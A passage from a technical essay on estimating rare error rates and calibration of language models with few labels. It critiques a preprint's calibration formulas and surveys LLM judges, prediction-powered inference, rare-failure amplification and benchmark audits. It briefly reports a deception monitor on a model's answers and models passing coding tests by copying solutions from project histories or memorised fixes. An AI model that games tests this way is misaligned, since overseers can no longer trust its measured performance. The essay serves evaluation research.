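For 14,000 questions, this means an error rate above 0.85% if L = 1, or above 1.0% with the 405B model's estimated L of 1.4. The model's measured error rate is 16% and its floor is 2.5 points, so it is well inside the horizon by his own criterion.

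He reaches the opposite conclusion by replacing the measured error rates with a formula, ε = N^(−0.5). For 405 billion parameters, the formula gives an error rate of 0.00016%, or about one mistake in 640,000 questions. The real error rate is 100,000 times as high. The same formula puts the horizon at a model with 14,000 parameters and gives that model an error rate of 0.85%. The appendix table lists 14,000, but the main text gives about 10 million for the same inputs, which doesn't follow from the formula.

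The exponent of 0.5 has no clear basis either. Wang attributes it to Chinchilla scaling, as the results of Hoffmann and colleagues are usually called. Their exponent for model size was 0.34, and it applied to training loss, not to errors on an exam. Wang may have been thinking of their finding that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, but that doesn't determine how fast errors fall.

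His measurements don't follow the formula even roughly. With an exponent of 0.5, the 405B model should make fewer than half as many mistakes as the 80B model, but their error rates were 16.0% and 16.5%. The models come from different developers and the smaller one is newer, so the comparison mostly shows how much the training recipe matters. The measurements are still a poor basis for computing a model's error rate from its parameter count, as the appendix does for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models whose developers never published their sizes.

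To fall from the measured error rate of 16% to 1%, a model would need 256 times as many parameters, or about 100 trillion, if the exponent is 0.5. With an exponent of 0.37, roughly the median from Krajewski's benchmarks after conversion to parameters, it would need about 1,800 times as many. A better recipe could reach 1% with a much smaller model, so the horizon is better defined by error rate than by size. The narrow band of confidences would also push the horizon further away. If the band has a width of 2ε, the floor becomes about (2Lε²/m)^(1/3), and on MMLU the floor would exceed the error rate only once the model errs about 0.02% of the time.

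### Accuracy gaps and calibration floors

The preprint's broadest practical claim is that 7 of 11 common benchmark settings are too small to confirm the improvements typically reported on them. Wang gets this number by comparing typical gains with the calibration floor. But on tests such as GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified, developers report accuracy (how many problems a model solves), and detecting gains in accuracy takes a smaller sample.

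The next table lists the seven settings that failed his comparison. The gains are the midpoints of his typical ranges. The last column gives the smallest difference in accuracy that would be significant at the 95% level between two models that have his assumed error rate and answer separate sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, the required difference is usually smaller.

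| Benchmark | Questions | Typical gain | Calibration floor | Gain needed for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one subject | 250 | 3.5 points | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| BBQ (social bias), one category | 500 | 6.5 points | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 10 points | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 10 points | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| WinoGender (gender bias) | 720 | 5 points | 5.2 | 3.1 |
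| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.5 points | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 3.5 points | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Six of the seven gains are large enough, though the GPQA Diamond gain only just is. The exception is a 3.5-point gain on 250 questions from one MMLU subject, which could easily be chance.

The comparison of individual MMLU subjects has a second problem. Wang reports that 77% of the differences between three models on 57 subjects are noise. But in the table for the 20 largest subjects, the floors don't depend on how many questions a subject has. They match the formula only if every subject has 57 questions, which is the number of subjects. Professional Law has 1,534 questions and a listed floor of 17.5 points, but the correct floor with L = 1 is 5.8.

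The best and worst models on Professional Law differ by 4 points in accuracy, which the table marks as noise. The standard error of the difference is about 1.65 points, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors. The gap on High School Macroeconomics is clearer, at 10.8 points or about four standard errors. It would exceed even the calibration floor if the calculation had used the subject's 390 questions. An ordinary test of accuracy that allows for picking the largest of three gaps shows a real difference in nine of the 20 subjects, compared with five in the table.

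Some of the underlying scores also look wrong. Llama 4 Maverick is listed with 7% accuracy on High School Mathematics, where guessing among four options would give 25%. On WinoGrande, it is listed as getting all 701 questions wrong, although each has two options and guessing would get about half of them right. The most likely cause is a fault in how the scoring program read the answers.

Another set of comparisons in the preprint uses the right kind of margin. Wang took published accuracies for well-known models and compared the gaps between them with twice the standard error. Of 64 pairs, 23% were too close to call or borderline, and the rest showed a clear difference. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by 0.4 points on MMLU, within the margin of 0.6, and none of the three pairs on GPQA Diamond was clearly separated. These findings are sound and are a good reason to report margins on leaderboards,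 but they concern accuracy rather than calibration, so they don't depend on the cube-root rate.

### Planning a calibration test

Wang also argues that regulators could not obtain enough labels to verify calibration for every demographic group. His main example, loosely based on the European Union's AI Act, has ten groups, the smallest with 5% of the population. With an error rate of 5%, L = 1 and a tolerance of 2 points, each group needs 6,250 labels. A random sample needs 125,000 people to include 6,250 from the smallest group. He then multiplies by ten to get 1.25 million, more than the 707,000 labelled chest X-rays he counts in three public collections.

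The multiplication is a mistake, because the same 125,000 people include enough members of every other group. He repeats it in his calculations for two American frameworks. With the mistake corrected, the frameworks require 400,000 and 300,000 labels, fewer than the 707,000 and 500,000 he counts as available. A tester who can choose whom to include needs even fewer. For ten separate groups, collecting 6,250 labels from each takes 62,500.

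The formula m = Lε/δ³ is still a reasonable starting point for planning such a test, if the tester treats it as a cautious estimate for a gap of unknown shape. L is the hardest input to supply. Wang estimates it from the differences between neighbouring bins, which sampling noise can inflate. For Qwen3-Next on MMLU, he reports 2.45 in one table and 5.00, the highest value his method allows, in another. Doubling L raises the floor by only 26%, but it doubles the number of labels needed to reach a given tolerance.

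If the railway company's ticket model errs 5% of the time, measuring its calibration error to within 2 points takes about 6,250 labels by this formula with L = 1. If the company only wants to know whether the model is overconfident overall, it can compare average confidence with accuracy, which takes about 460 labels for the same 2-point margin. That comparison would miss a model that is overconfident about missed connections and equally underconfident about opening hours. To detect this, the company has to check the two kinds of question separately.

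## Ways of verifying with fewer labels

If the ticket model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, the clerk has to check about 15,000 answers to estimate that rate to within half its value. The company can reduce the work by replacing some of the clerk's labels with evidence that is easier to get, such as another model's verdicts or a good guess about which questions are hard. How much work this saves depends on how good the evidence is, and several of these methods work worst when errors are rare.

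### Judging without any labels

The cheapest option is to use no labels. The company could have a second language model grade the answers (LLM-as-a-judge). It could also ask the ticket model each question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. Wang argues that no method without labels can measure calibration error, however good the judge is.

His proof compares two worlds with the same questions, answers and stated confidences. In one, the model is perfectly calibrated (error 0), and in the other its calibration error is 1, the highest possible. Without labels, a tester sees identical data in both worlds and has to report the same estimate, V. The errors in that estimate, |V − 0| and |V − 1|, add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

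The proof mistakenly requires the model's accuracy to exceed its confidence by 100 percentage points, so a model that is 90% confident would have to be right 190% of the time. This is easy to fix by using a model that is always wrong instead. Its calibration error equals its average confidence, so if that confidence is 99%, the worst-case error is at least 49.5 points.

A bigger limitation is that the bound is a worst case over all possible truths, including absurd ones. If the model answers multiplication questions, the judge could be a pocket calculator. The theorem covers the calculator because it uses only the questions and answers. Its worst-case error is about 1/2 because the theorem allows for a world in which 17 × 23 isn't 391, although a tester can rule that out without labels. The argument does show that a tester needs some outside reason to trust a judge. For example, a model that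 has learned last year's fares may give the same wrong fare every time, and a judge that has learned the same fares will approve it.

The construction also ignores the error rate. Most of Wang's other theorems take ε as given, but in the repaired proof one of the two worlds has an error rate of 100%. If the company already knows ε, the calibration error can't exceed

ε + (1 − average confidence)

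If a model has an error rate of 1% and an average confidence of 99%, its calibration error is between 0 and 2 points, so a tester who guesses 1 point is wrong by at most 1 point. The company would still have needed labels to learn the error rate.

Wang also tested whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap. He found no significant correlation for most models and benchmarks, and he presents this as support for the theorem. But he calculated the correlations across confidence bins, and some of the significance values he reports match tests on only three to five bins, too few for a non-significant result to be much evidence against a correlation.

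### Correcting a judge with a small labelled set

A judge becomes much more useful if the clerk checks some of its verdicts. The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For an error rate, the calculation is

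estimate = judge's error rate on the large set + (clerk's error rate − judge's error rate) on the small set

For example, the judge might flag 1.4% of 100,000 answers as wrong. The clerk then checks a random 1,000 of them and finds that 1.0% are wrong, while the judge flagged 1.5% of the same 1,000. The judge overcounts by 0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.9%. The correction works whatever the cause of the judge's bias, as long as the clerk's sample is drawn at random from the same questions.

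A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. With the best weight and unlimited judged answers, it requires 1 − ρ² times the usual number of labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the clerk's. The table applies this to a ticket model with a 1% error rate.

| Errors the judge catches | Right answers it wrongly flags | Judge's accuracy | Labels saved |
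|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 13% |
| 100% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 58% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 94% |

The judge in the top row is 99% accurate but useless, because it approves everything. Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's value when errors are rare. A judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of right answers would cut the number of labels needed for a ±50% estimate from 1,500 to about 640. Those 640 labeled answers would include only six or seven wrong ones, so the usual margin of error would itself be rough.

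In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate at marking than the model is at answering, correcting it can save at most about half the labels. For rare errors the reason is fairly simple, because ρ² is then close to

(share of errors the judge catches) × (share of its flags that are correct)

A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as the model. If the model gives 100 wrong answers and the judge catches 80, the judge's mistakes are the 20 it missed and at least 80 right answers it wrongly flagged. At most half of its flags are then correct, and ρ² can't exceed about one half.

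This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. A judge can get around the limit if it has something the ticket model lacks, such as access to the fare table.

Savings also shrink if the judge stays the same while the model improves. The judge that saves 58% in the table would save only 14% if the model's error rate fell to 0.1%, because most of its flags would then be false alarms. Under a proportional tolerance, the number of labels therefore grows at least as fast as 1/ε unless the judge's false alarms also become rarer.

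Judges of open-ended answers are often much less accurate than those in the table. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, and its predictions were correct 68.34% of the time. If each side wins about half the comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is about 0.37 and the saving is about 13%.

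#### Testing against a limit with a judge

PPI estimates a rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a judge to show that an error rate is below a limit. People first label a small set of answers, which gives estimates of two properties of the judge: its true positive rate (TPR), the share of errors it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of right answers it wrongly flags. If the model's error rate is exactly at the limit a, the judge should flag a share of

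a′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·a

The model passes if the judge flags fewer answers than this on a large unlabelled set, by a margin that allows for sampling error in all three measurements.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used an error-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. With those settings, a judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers would flag 30% of the answers of a model at the limit. For 95% confidence, the test subtracts a margin of 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its answers, which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%. A test on the 100 human labels alone would pass the model at about 18%, so the 10,000 judge verdicts barely help.

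Nearly all of the margin comes from not knowing the judge's two rates precisely. If the tester knew them exactly, the margin would be 0.8 points, and the model would pass at an error rate of about 24%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. They found it in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, where PPI usually approved more good models than their own test but fewer than the version with known rates. The advantage of their test is that the company learns how good its judge is.

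Feng and colleagues also derived the condition under which a judge beats direct testing, which becomes much stricter when errors are rare. If the error limit is 25% and the true error rate is 20%, a judge that catches 90% of errors has to wrongly flag fewer than about 11% of right answers. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.8%, it has to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.5%. Measuring such a judge is also hard, because a random sample of 100 labeled answers would contain only about one error. They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

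*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the same two rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. This helps if a judge is good at checking fares and bad at checking connections, but the clerk then has to find enough errors of each kind.

### Choosing which questions to label

A random sample of passengers' questions contains many easy ones that the model almost never gets wrong. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a second model to predict where errors are likely, choosing those questions more often, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate is still right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as every question has some chance of being chosen.

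A simple version needs only two groups. Suppose 10% of questions concern missed connections, and the model errs on 8.2% of those and 0.2% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1%. The best plan assigns about 41% of the labels to missed connections and weights each group's error rate by its true share of the questions. Estimating the overall rate to within half a percentage point then takes about 700 labels instead of 1,500.

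The company doesn't know those error rates in advance, and a wrong guess can increase the number of labels it needs. If the model errs 1% of the time in both groups, the same plan needs 39% more labels than a random sample, because it checks too few of the questions that passengers mostly ask. Labeling a small random sample first would help catch a wrong guess. Most versions of PPI also assume that testers choose questions without looking at earlier results, so a company that combines the two methods needs one of the newer versions that allow adaptive choice.

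#### Wang's claim about active calibration tests

Wang claims a far larger reduction in labels for calibration if the tester can choose which confidence levels to check. The achievable error with m labels would fall from (Lε/m)^(1/3) to √(ε/m), so the number of labels needed for a tolerance δ would fall from Lε/δ³ to ε/δ². With an error rate ε of 5%, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and L = 1, that would be 125 labels instead of 6,250, ignoring constant factors.

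In his method, the tester first uses half the labels at N evenly spaced confidence levels to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each. Where the direction is clear, noise no longer inflates the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the tester can measure it efficiently with the remaining labels. Levels where the estimated gap is within two standard errors of zero remain unresolved.

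The proof's next step, that the unresolved region must be narrow because of the Lipschitz limit, does not follow. The limit restricts only how fast the gap can change, so the gap can stay near zero across a wide range of confidence levels. For a well-calibrated model, the gap is near zero at every confidence level, so the whole range can remain unresolved.

The example with 125 labels shows how much this step matters. Wang's formula N = L√(m/ε) gives 50 confidence levels, with 1.25 labels each in the first phase. The standard error at each level is 20 points, so the method can't resolve gaps smaller than 40 points, although the tolerance is 2 points. The other half of the proof is sound, and shows that no active method can improve on √(ε/m) in the worst case. So 125 is a lower limit on the number of labels, up to a constant, but Wang's argument doesn't show that any method reaches it.

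He also tested the method on three models' answers to MMLU. With 2,000 labels, its errors were 0.8 to 0.9 points, close to what his formula predicts. But these are the same overconfident models as before, so a tester could get about the same precision from 2,000 random questions by subtracting accuracy from average confidence.

#### Reusing an earlier test

Another proposal in the preprint is to start from a calibration test of an earlier version of the model and estimate only how the gap has changed. If the change has Lipschitz constant L_h, a tolerance of δ requires about L_h·ε/δ³ labels. When the change varies with confidence a tenth as fast as the gap does, this method needs a tenth as many labels as estimating the gap from scratch.

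Wang claims a thousandfold saving when the change is a tenth the size of the tolerance. His formula gives the reverse, because it divides by the cube of the smaller number. If the company knew the change was this small, it could skip the new test, but finding that out takes labels.

### Making rare failures common

Developers often test for rare failures by sampling many outputs and counting the failures. OpenAI's report on its o1 model, for example, describes a deception monitor that flagged 0.17% of the model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. Even a sample that large may contain no examples of much rarer failures.

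Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it common, measuring its rate, and extrapolating back to the original rate. Their running example is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, after extra training to write secure code. When the model compares two secret strings, it should use a function whose running time doesn't depend on them. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the strings.

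The extra training changed the probability of each possible next token, and ALE runs this change in reverse. For each token it calculates

log p_α = log p_base + α·(log p_base − log p_trained) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original in the opposite direction from the training, and the insecure code becomes more common.

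The next step is to find a value of α at which failures are common but the failure rate isn't close to its maximum. ALE does this without labels by generating 128 outputs at each value and measuring how far their probabilities have moved from those under the original model. In the example, the method gave α = 4.5, at which 124 of 1,024 outputs (about 12%) were insecure.

The method then extends a straight line back to α = −1, using the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate at the chosen point. It estimates this slope from the same batch by averaging, over the failed outputs, how fast each one's log-probability increases with α. The only error in this slope estimate is sampling error.

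In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. ALE used at most about 1,000 labelled outputs and estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. At that rate, a direct test of 400,000 outputs would find four failures on average, and its estimate would also be within a factor of three of the true rate about 90% of the time. ALE therefore needs roughly 400 times fewer labels at this precision, which is much looser than the ±50% used for the ticket model.

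The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight. Even if it does, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6, because going from 12% to one in 100,000 lowers the natural logarithm of the rate by 9.4. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried weighting each failed output in the batch by how likely it was under the target model relative to the amplified one. This was more accurate for short pieces of code, which fail in only one way. For longer functions, amplification didn't always reproduce every kind of failure, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off.

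ALE also requires every next-token probability from both versions of the model, which outsiders can't get for most commercial systems. If the extra training didn't affect the failure in question, ALE has no direction to reverse.

#### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods estimate how often a rare failure occurs by measuring a series of likelier steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, is about as likely as 20 coin tosses all landing heads. The methods start with a population of random cases and score each for how close it is to failing. They discard the lower-scoring cases, replace them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeat until the cases fail. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares that survived each round.

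Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to estimating the probability that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. In their tests, the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching for inputs that trigger such a rare token often finds none, so the estimate is zero. They therefore altered the model's internal activity instead of its input text, and used a fitted distribution to keep the altered cases realistic.

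The main alternative to Parulekar and Liu's method splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines the parts, which turns 1,000 patterns into a million. It assumes that the two parts are independent, and it tended to overestimate rare events. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate on one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on a two-layer model. The alternative can do better when underestimates count for much more.

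Splitting has its own bias if the fitted distribution doesn't match the model's real activity. The models were also tiny. Software could recognise the failure and score how close each case came to it, but there is no obvious way to score how close a model came to giving a wrong answer about a train fare.

#### Extrapolating to more attempts

Some tests estimate how many prompts will cause a failure at least once when people try each of them thousands of times. The average failure rate isn't enough to work this out. If 100 prompts each cause a failure 1% of the time, about 63 of them will have caused at least one after 100 attempts each. If one prompt always causes a failure and the other 99 never do, the average rate is the same but the count stays at one.

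In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimate how failure rates vary between prompts. They count the failures on each prompt, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the counts, and use it to calculate the share of prompts that will fail at least once in k attempts. They tested the method on harmful requests, mathematics and programming, and the event they counted could also be a success on a hard problem. Using 10,000 samples in total, the method predicted the results of 10,000 samples per prompt much more accurately than earlier methods did.

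Earlier researchers often fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that the fitted points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and that a power law may appear only after more attempts than the tester can make.

Their forecast relies on the shape of the curve near zero, where they have the least data. For large k, the share of prompts that have never failed falls roughly as k to the power −a, where a is the constant that sets this shape. They therefore take more samples from the prompts with the fewest failures so far, but it is possible to focus on these prompts too much. Under their theorem for a simpler estimator, the most samples go to prompts that fail about once in 2k attempts, and relatively few go to prompts that almost never fail. Jones and colleagues (2025) use a related method, extrapolating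 from the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the worst ones in a much larger set.

### Testing the steps on the way to a failure

Some failures require a system to pass several stages in order. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all of them in one run is the product of the chances at each stage. A tester can therefore show that the overall chance is tiny by measuring only the larger chances at each stage.

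A tester has to see 29,956 runs fail to show directly, with 95% confidence, that a run succeeds less than once in 10,000 times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive a rule that requires only 150 failures at each of two stages (300 in total), or 8 at each of four (32 in total).

Over many attempts, the risk depends on how much progress survives a failure, as in the earlier four-stage example. With B attempts at single stages, the chance of completing k stages is at most the product of the stage chances multiplied by the number of ways k successes could fall among the B attempts. If every failure erases all progress, the successes must be consecutive, so there are B − k + 1 ways. If failures erase nothing, any k of the B attempts could be the successes. With four stages and ten attempts, the counts are 7 and 210.

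The bound also requires that the system can't skip a stage. The earlier assumption that no stage is easier in real use must hold whatever happened in the previous stages, and this assumption can easily fail. Suppose one user in ten gives the system a tool that gets it through both stages of a two-stage task, and the system fails both stages without it. Fresh tests of each stage would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates suggests a 1% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 10%.

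The railway company could try this on wrong refunds, which happen only if the model approves a bad claim and a separate payment check then misses it. But a forged ticket that gets past the model may well get past the payment check too, so the company would have to test the check on claims that the model wrongly approved. The rule also gives no result if the system passes any stage during the test, which is more likely with a more capable system.

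The table below lists the savings from the worked examples and experiments above.

| Method | Saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without labels | All labels | The judge is reliable on these questions and this model |
| PPI | 13% to 94% in the examples, and at most about half if the judge is no more accurate than the model | The clerk checks a random sample of the judged answers |
| Judge-based test of a limit | Small with 100 labels, larger if the judge's two rates are well known | The labelled set contains enough errors to measure the judge |
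| Choosing likely errors | 54% in the example, or 39% more labels if the guess is wrong | The tester can predict which questions are hard |
| Choosing confidence levels | 98% claimed by Wang, not proved | The gap is clearly above or below zero at most levels |
| Reusing a calibration test | 90% if the change varies a tenth as fast as the gap | The earlier test measured the gap accurately |
| ALE | About 400-fold at one failure in 100,000, to within a factor of three | The trend stays straight and amplification brings back the same failures |
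| Splitting | Replaces direct sampling for events as rare as one in a billion | Software can score closeness to failure, and the fitted distribution is right |
| Fitting a beta distribution | 10,000 samples in total instead of 10,000 per prompt | The curve is right for prompts that rarely fail |
| Testing stages | 99% with two stages and 99.9% with four | There are no shortcuts, and no stage is easier in real use |

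## Wrong answer keys, costly labels and long tasks

Every method that reduces the number of labels needed still depends on the clerk marking some answers accurately. If some of those marks are wrong, collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error they cause.

### Wrong keys and rare errors

Suppose the railway company tests its ticket model on yes/no questions, such as whether a ticket is valid on a certain train, and compares the answers with a recorded answer key. The model is wrong with probability ε, and the key is wrong with probability η, the answer-key error rate. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

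disagreement = ε(1 − η) + η(1 − ε) = ε + η − 2εη

If the model is wrong on 1% of questions and the answer key is wrong on 3%, the two disagree on 3.94%. With 1,000 questions, the company would estimate the model's error rate at about 3.9%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. With a million questions, the margin would shrink to 0.04 points, and the company would be almost certain of an estimate nearly four times the true rate.

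| Model's true error rate | Disagreement with a key that is 3% wrong | Share of disagreements that are the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18.0% | 86% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |

Cutting a model's true error rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the measured rate by less than a point. This key is good enough for every model in the table if the tolerance is fixed at five points, and for none if it is fixed at one point. If the tolerance is proportional to the error rate, the key has to improve along with the model. For example, with a tolerance of half the error rate, the key is good enough for a model that errs 16% of the time but not for one that errs 5% of the time.

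If the company knows the key's error rate, η, it can solve the formula for the model's error rate, ε. But to get ε to within half a percentage point, it must know η about as precisely, which means carefully re-marking about 4,500 entries in the key. It could measure the model's 1% error rate directly, to the same precision, with only 1,500 labels of that quality.

Re-marking only the disagreements takes much less work. Among 1,500 questions there would be about 59, and a careful reader would find that about 15 were the model's mistakes. This misses questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, there should be fewer than one of these in 1,500 questions, but if they share a source of mistakes, there could be many more.

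### Audits of popular tests

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer. One contradictory school mathematics problem started with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty.

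Of the 3,062 questions sampled from the fourteen text-only benchmarks, the team deleted 310 and corrected the answers to 26. Strictly wrong answers therefore made up less than 1% of the sample, and faulty questions made up 10%. Two of the three logic tests had no faults, while three reading tests had 193 bad questions out of 750. For GSM8K, the paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5%, but its table lists 27 flawed questions out of 300, or 9%. These counts are lower limits, because nobody re-read a question if every model agreed with the key.

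On most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real errors, and on most of the cleaned tests no model got everything right. The models were the leading ones in January 2025, yet most of them misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. A developer who blamed a bad answer key for the last 5% of errors on GSM8K would have overlooked mistakes like these. The cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions, so by the rule of three even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.1%.

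Harder questions are harder to write correctly. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours and, for the hardest, days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. If all 19 had wrong recorded answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

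#### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

In software benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests. A model receives a description of a fault in a real program and changes the code, which is then checked with tests the model has not seen. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

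That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% unsolved, so faulty tests could account for most of the failures.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

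A model can pass such tests if its training data included the original solution. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve, and in one case its reasoning referred to release notes that mention the hidden requirement. The model's mistakes are then no longer independent of the answer key's, and a model that has memorized more solutions can outscore one that is better at programming.

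OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

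These broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the agents left only 531 tasks unmarked, so at least 56 of the passes were on tasks the agents considered broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

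An audit that starts from a model's failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, because lenient tests let wrong solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead checked 100 randomly chosen problems and found that leniency was the most common fault. Lenient tests undermine a claim that errors are rare more than strict tests do, because they hide errors.

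### Who can mark hard work

A clerk can re-check a disputed fare in a couple of minutes. On harder questions, the person marking may not notice that an answer is wrong. In "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlooked the models' mistakes on difficult questions. Those models are now long out of date, but markers still miss errors.

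If a marker recognises a share s of the wrong answers and never objects to a right one, she will report an error rate of sε, where ε is the true rate. If s is 70% and she finds no mistakes in 299 answers, this shows only that the true error rate is below 1.4%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 427 answers. Missed errors shrink the estimate by the same factor whether errors are common or rare, so extra labels can make up for them if s is known. False alarms, like a wrong key, add a nearly constant amount, which is large compared with a low error rate. The factor s may fall as models improve, if the remaining mistakes are the hardest to spot.

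Specialists also disagree. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases for the kinds of fault that the agents had flagged. The measured error rate can depend even more on who judges the work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an online summary of work by the research organisation METR, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. This figure is second-hand.

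Some work has no automatic test. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, so a model would be a poor substitute for a human marker there.

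Expert marking is expensive. If a mathematician needs four hours to check each answer, checking 299 answers takes about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Even if every answer is correct, that supports only a 1% limit on the error rate. A limit of 0.1% takes about six years. If better models also get harder work, each label takes longer, so a developer can infer little about cost from the earlier calculation that the number of labels grows more slowly than the training compute.

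Difficult tests therefore tend to be small. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The test can measure almost no further progress, yet one mistake in 41 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some very hard work is easy to check. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. The check requires no mathematical insight and is as strict for a long proof as for a short one. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem proves something else, but this usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

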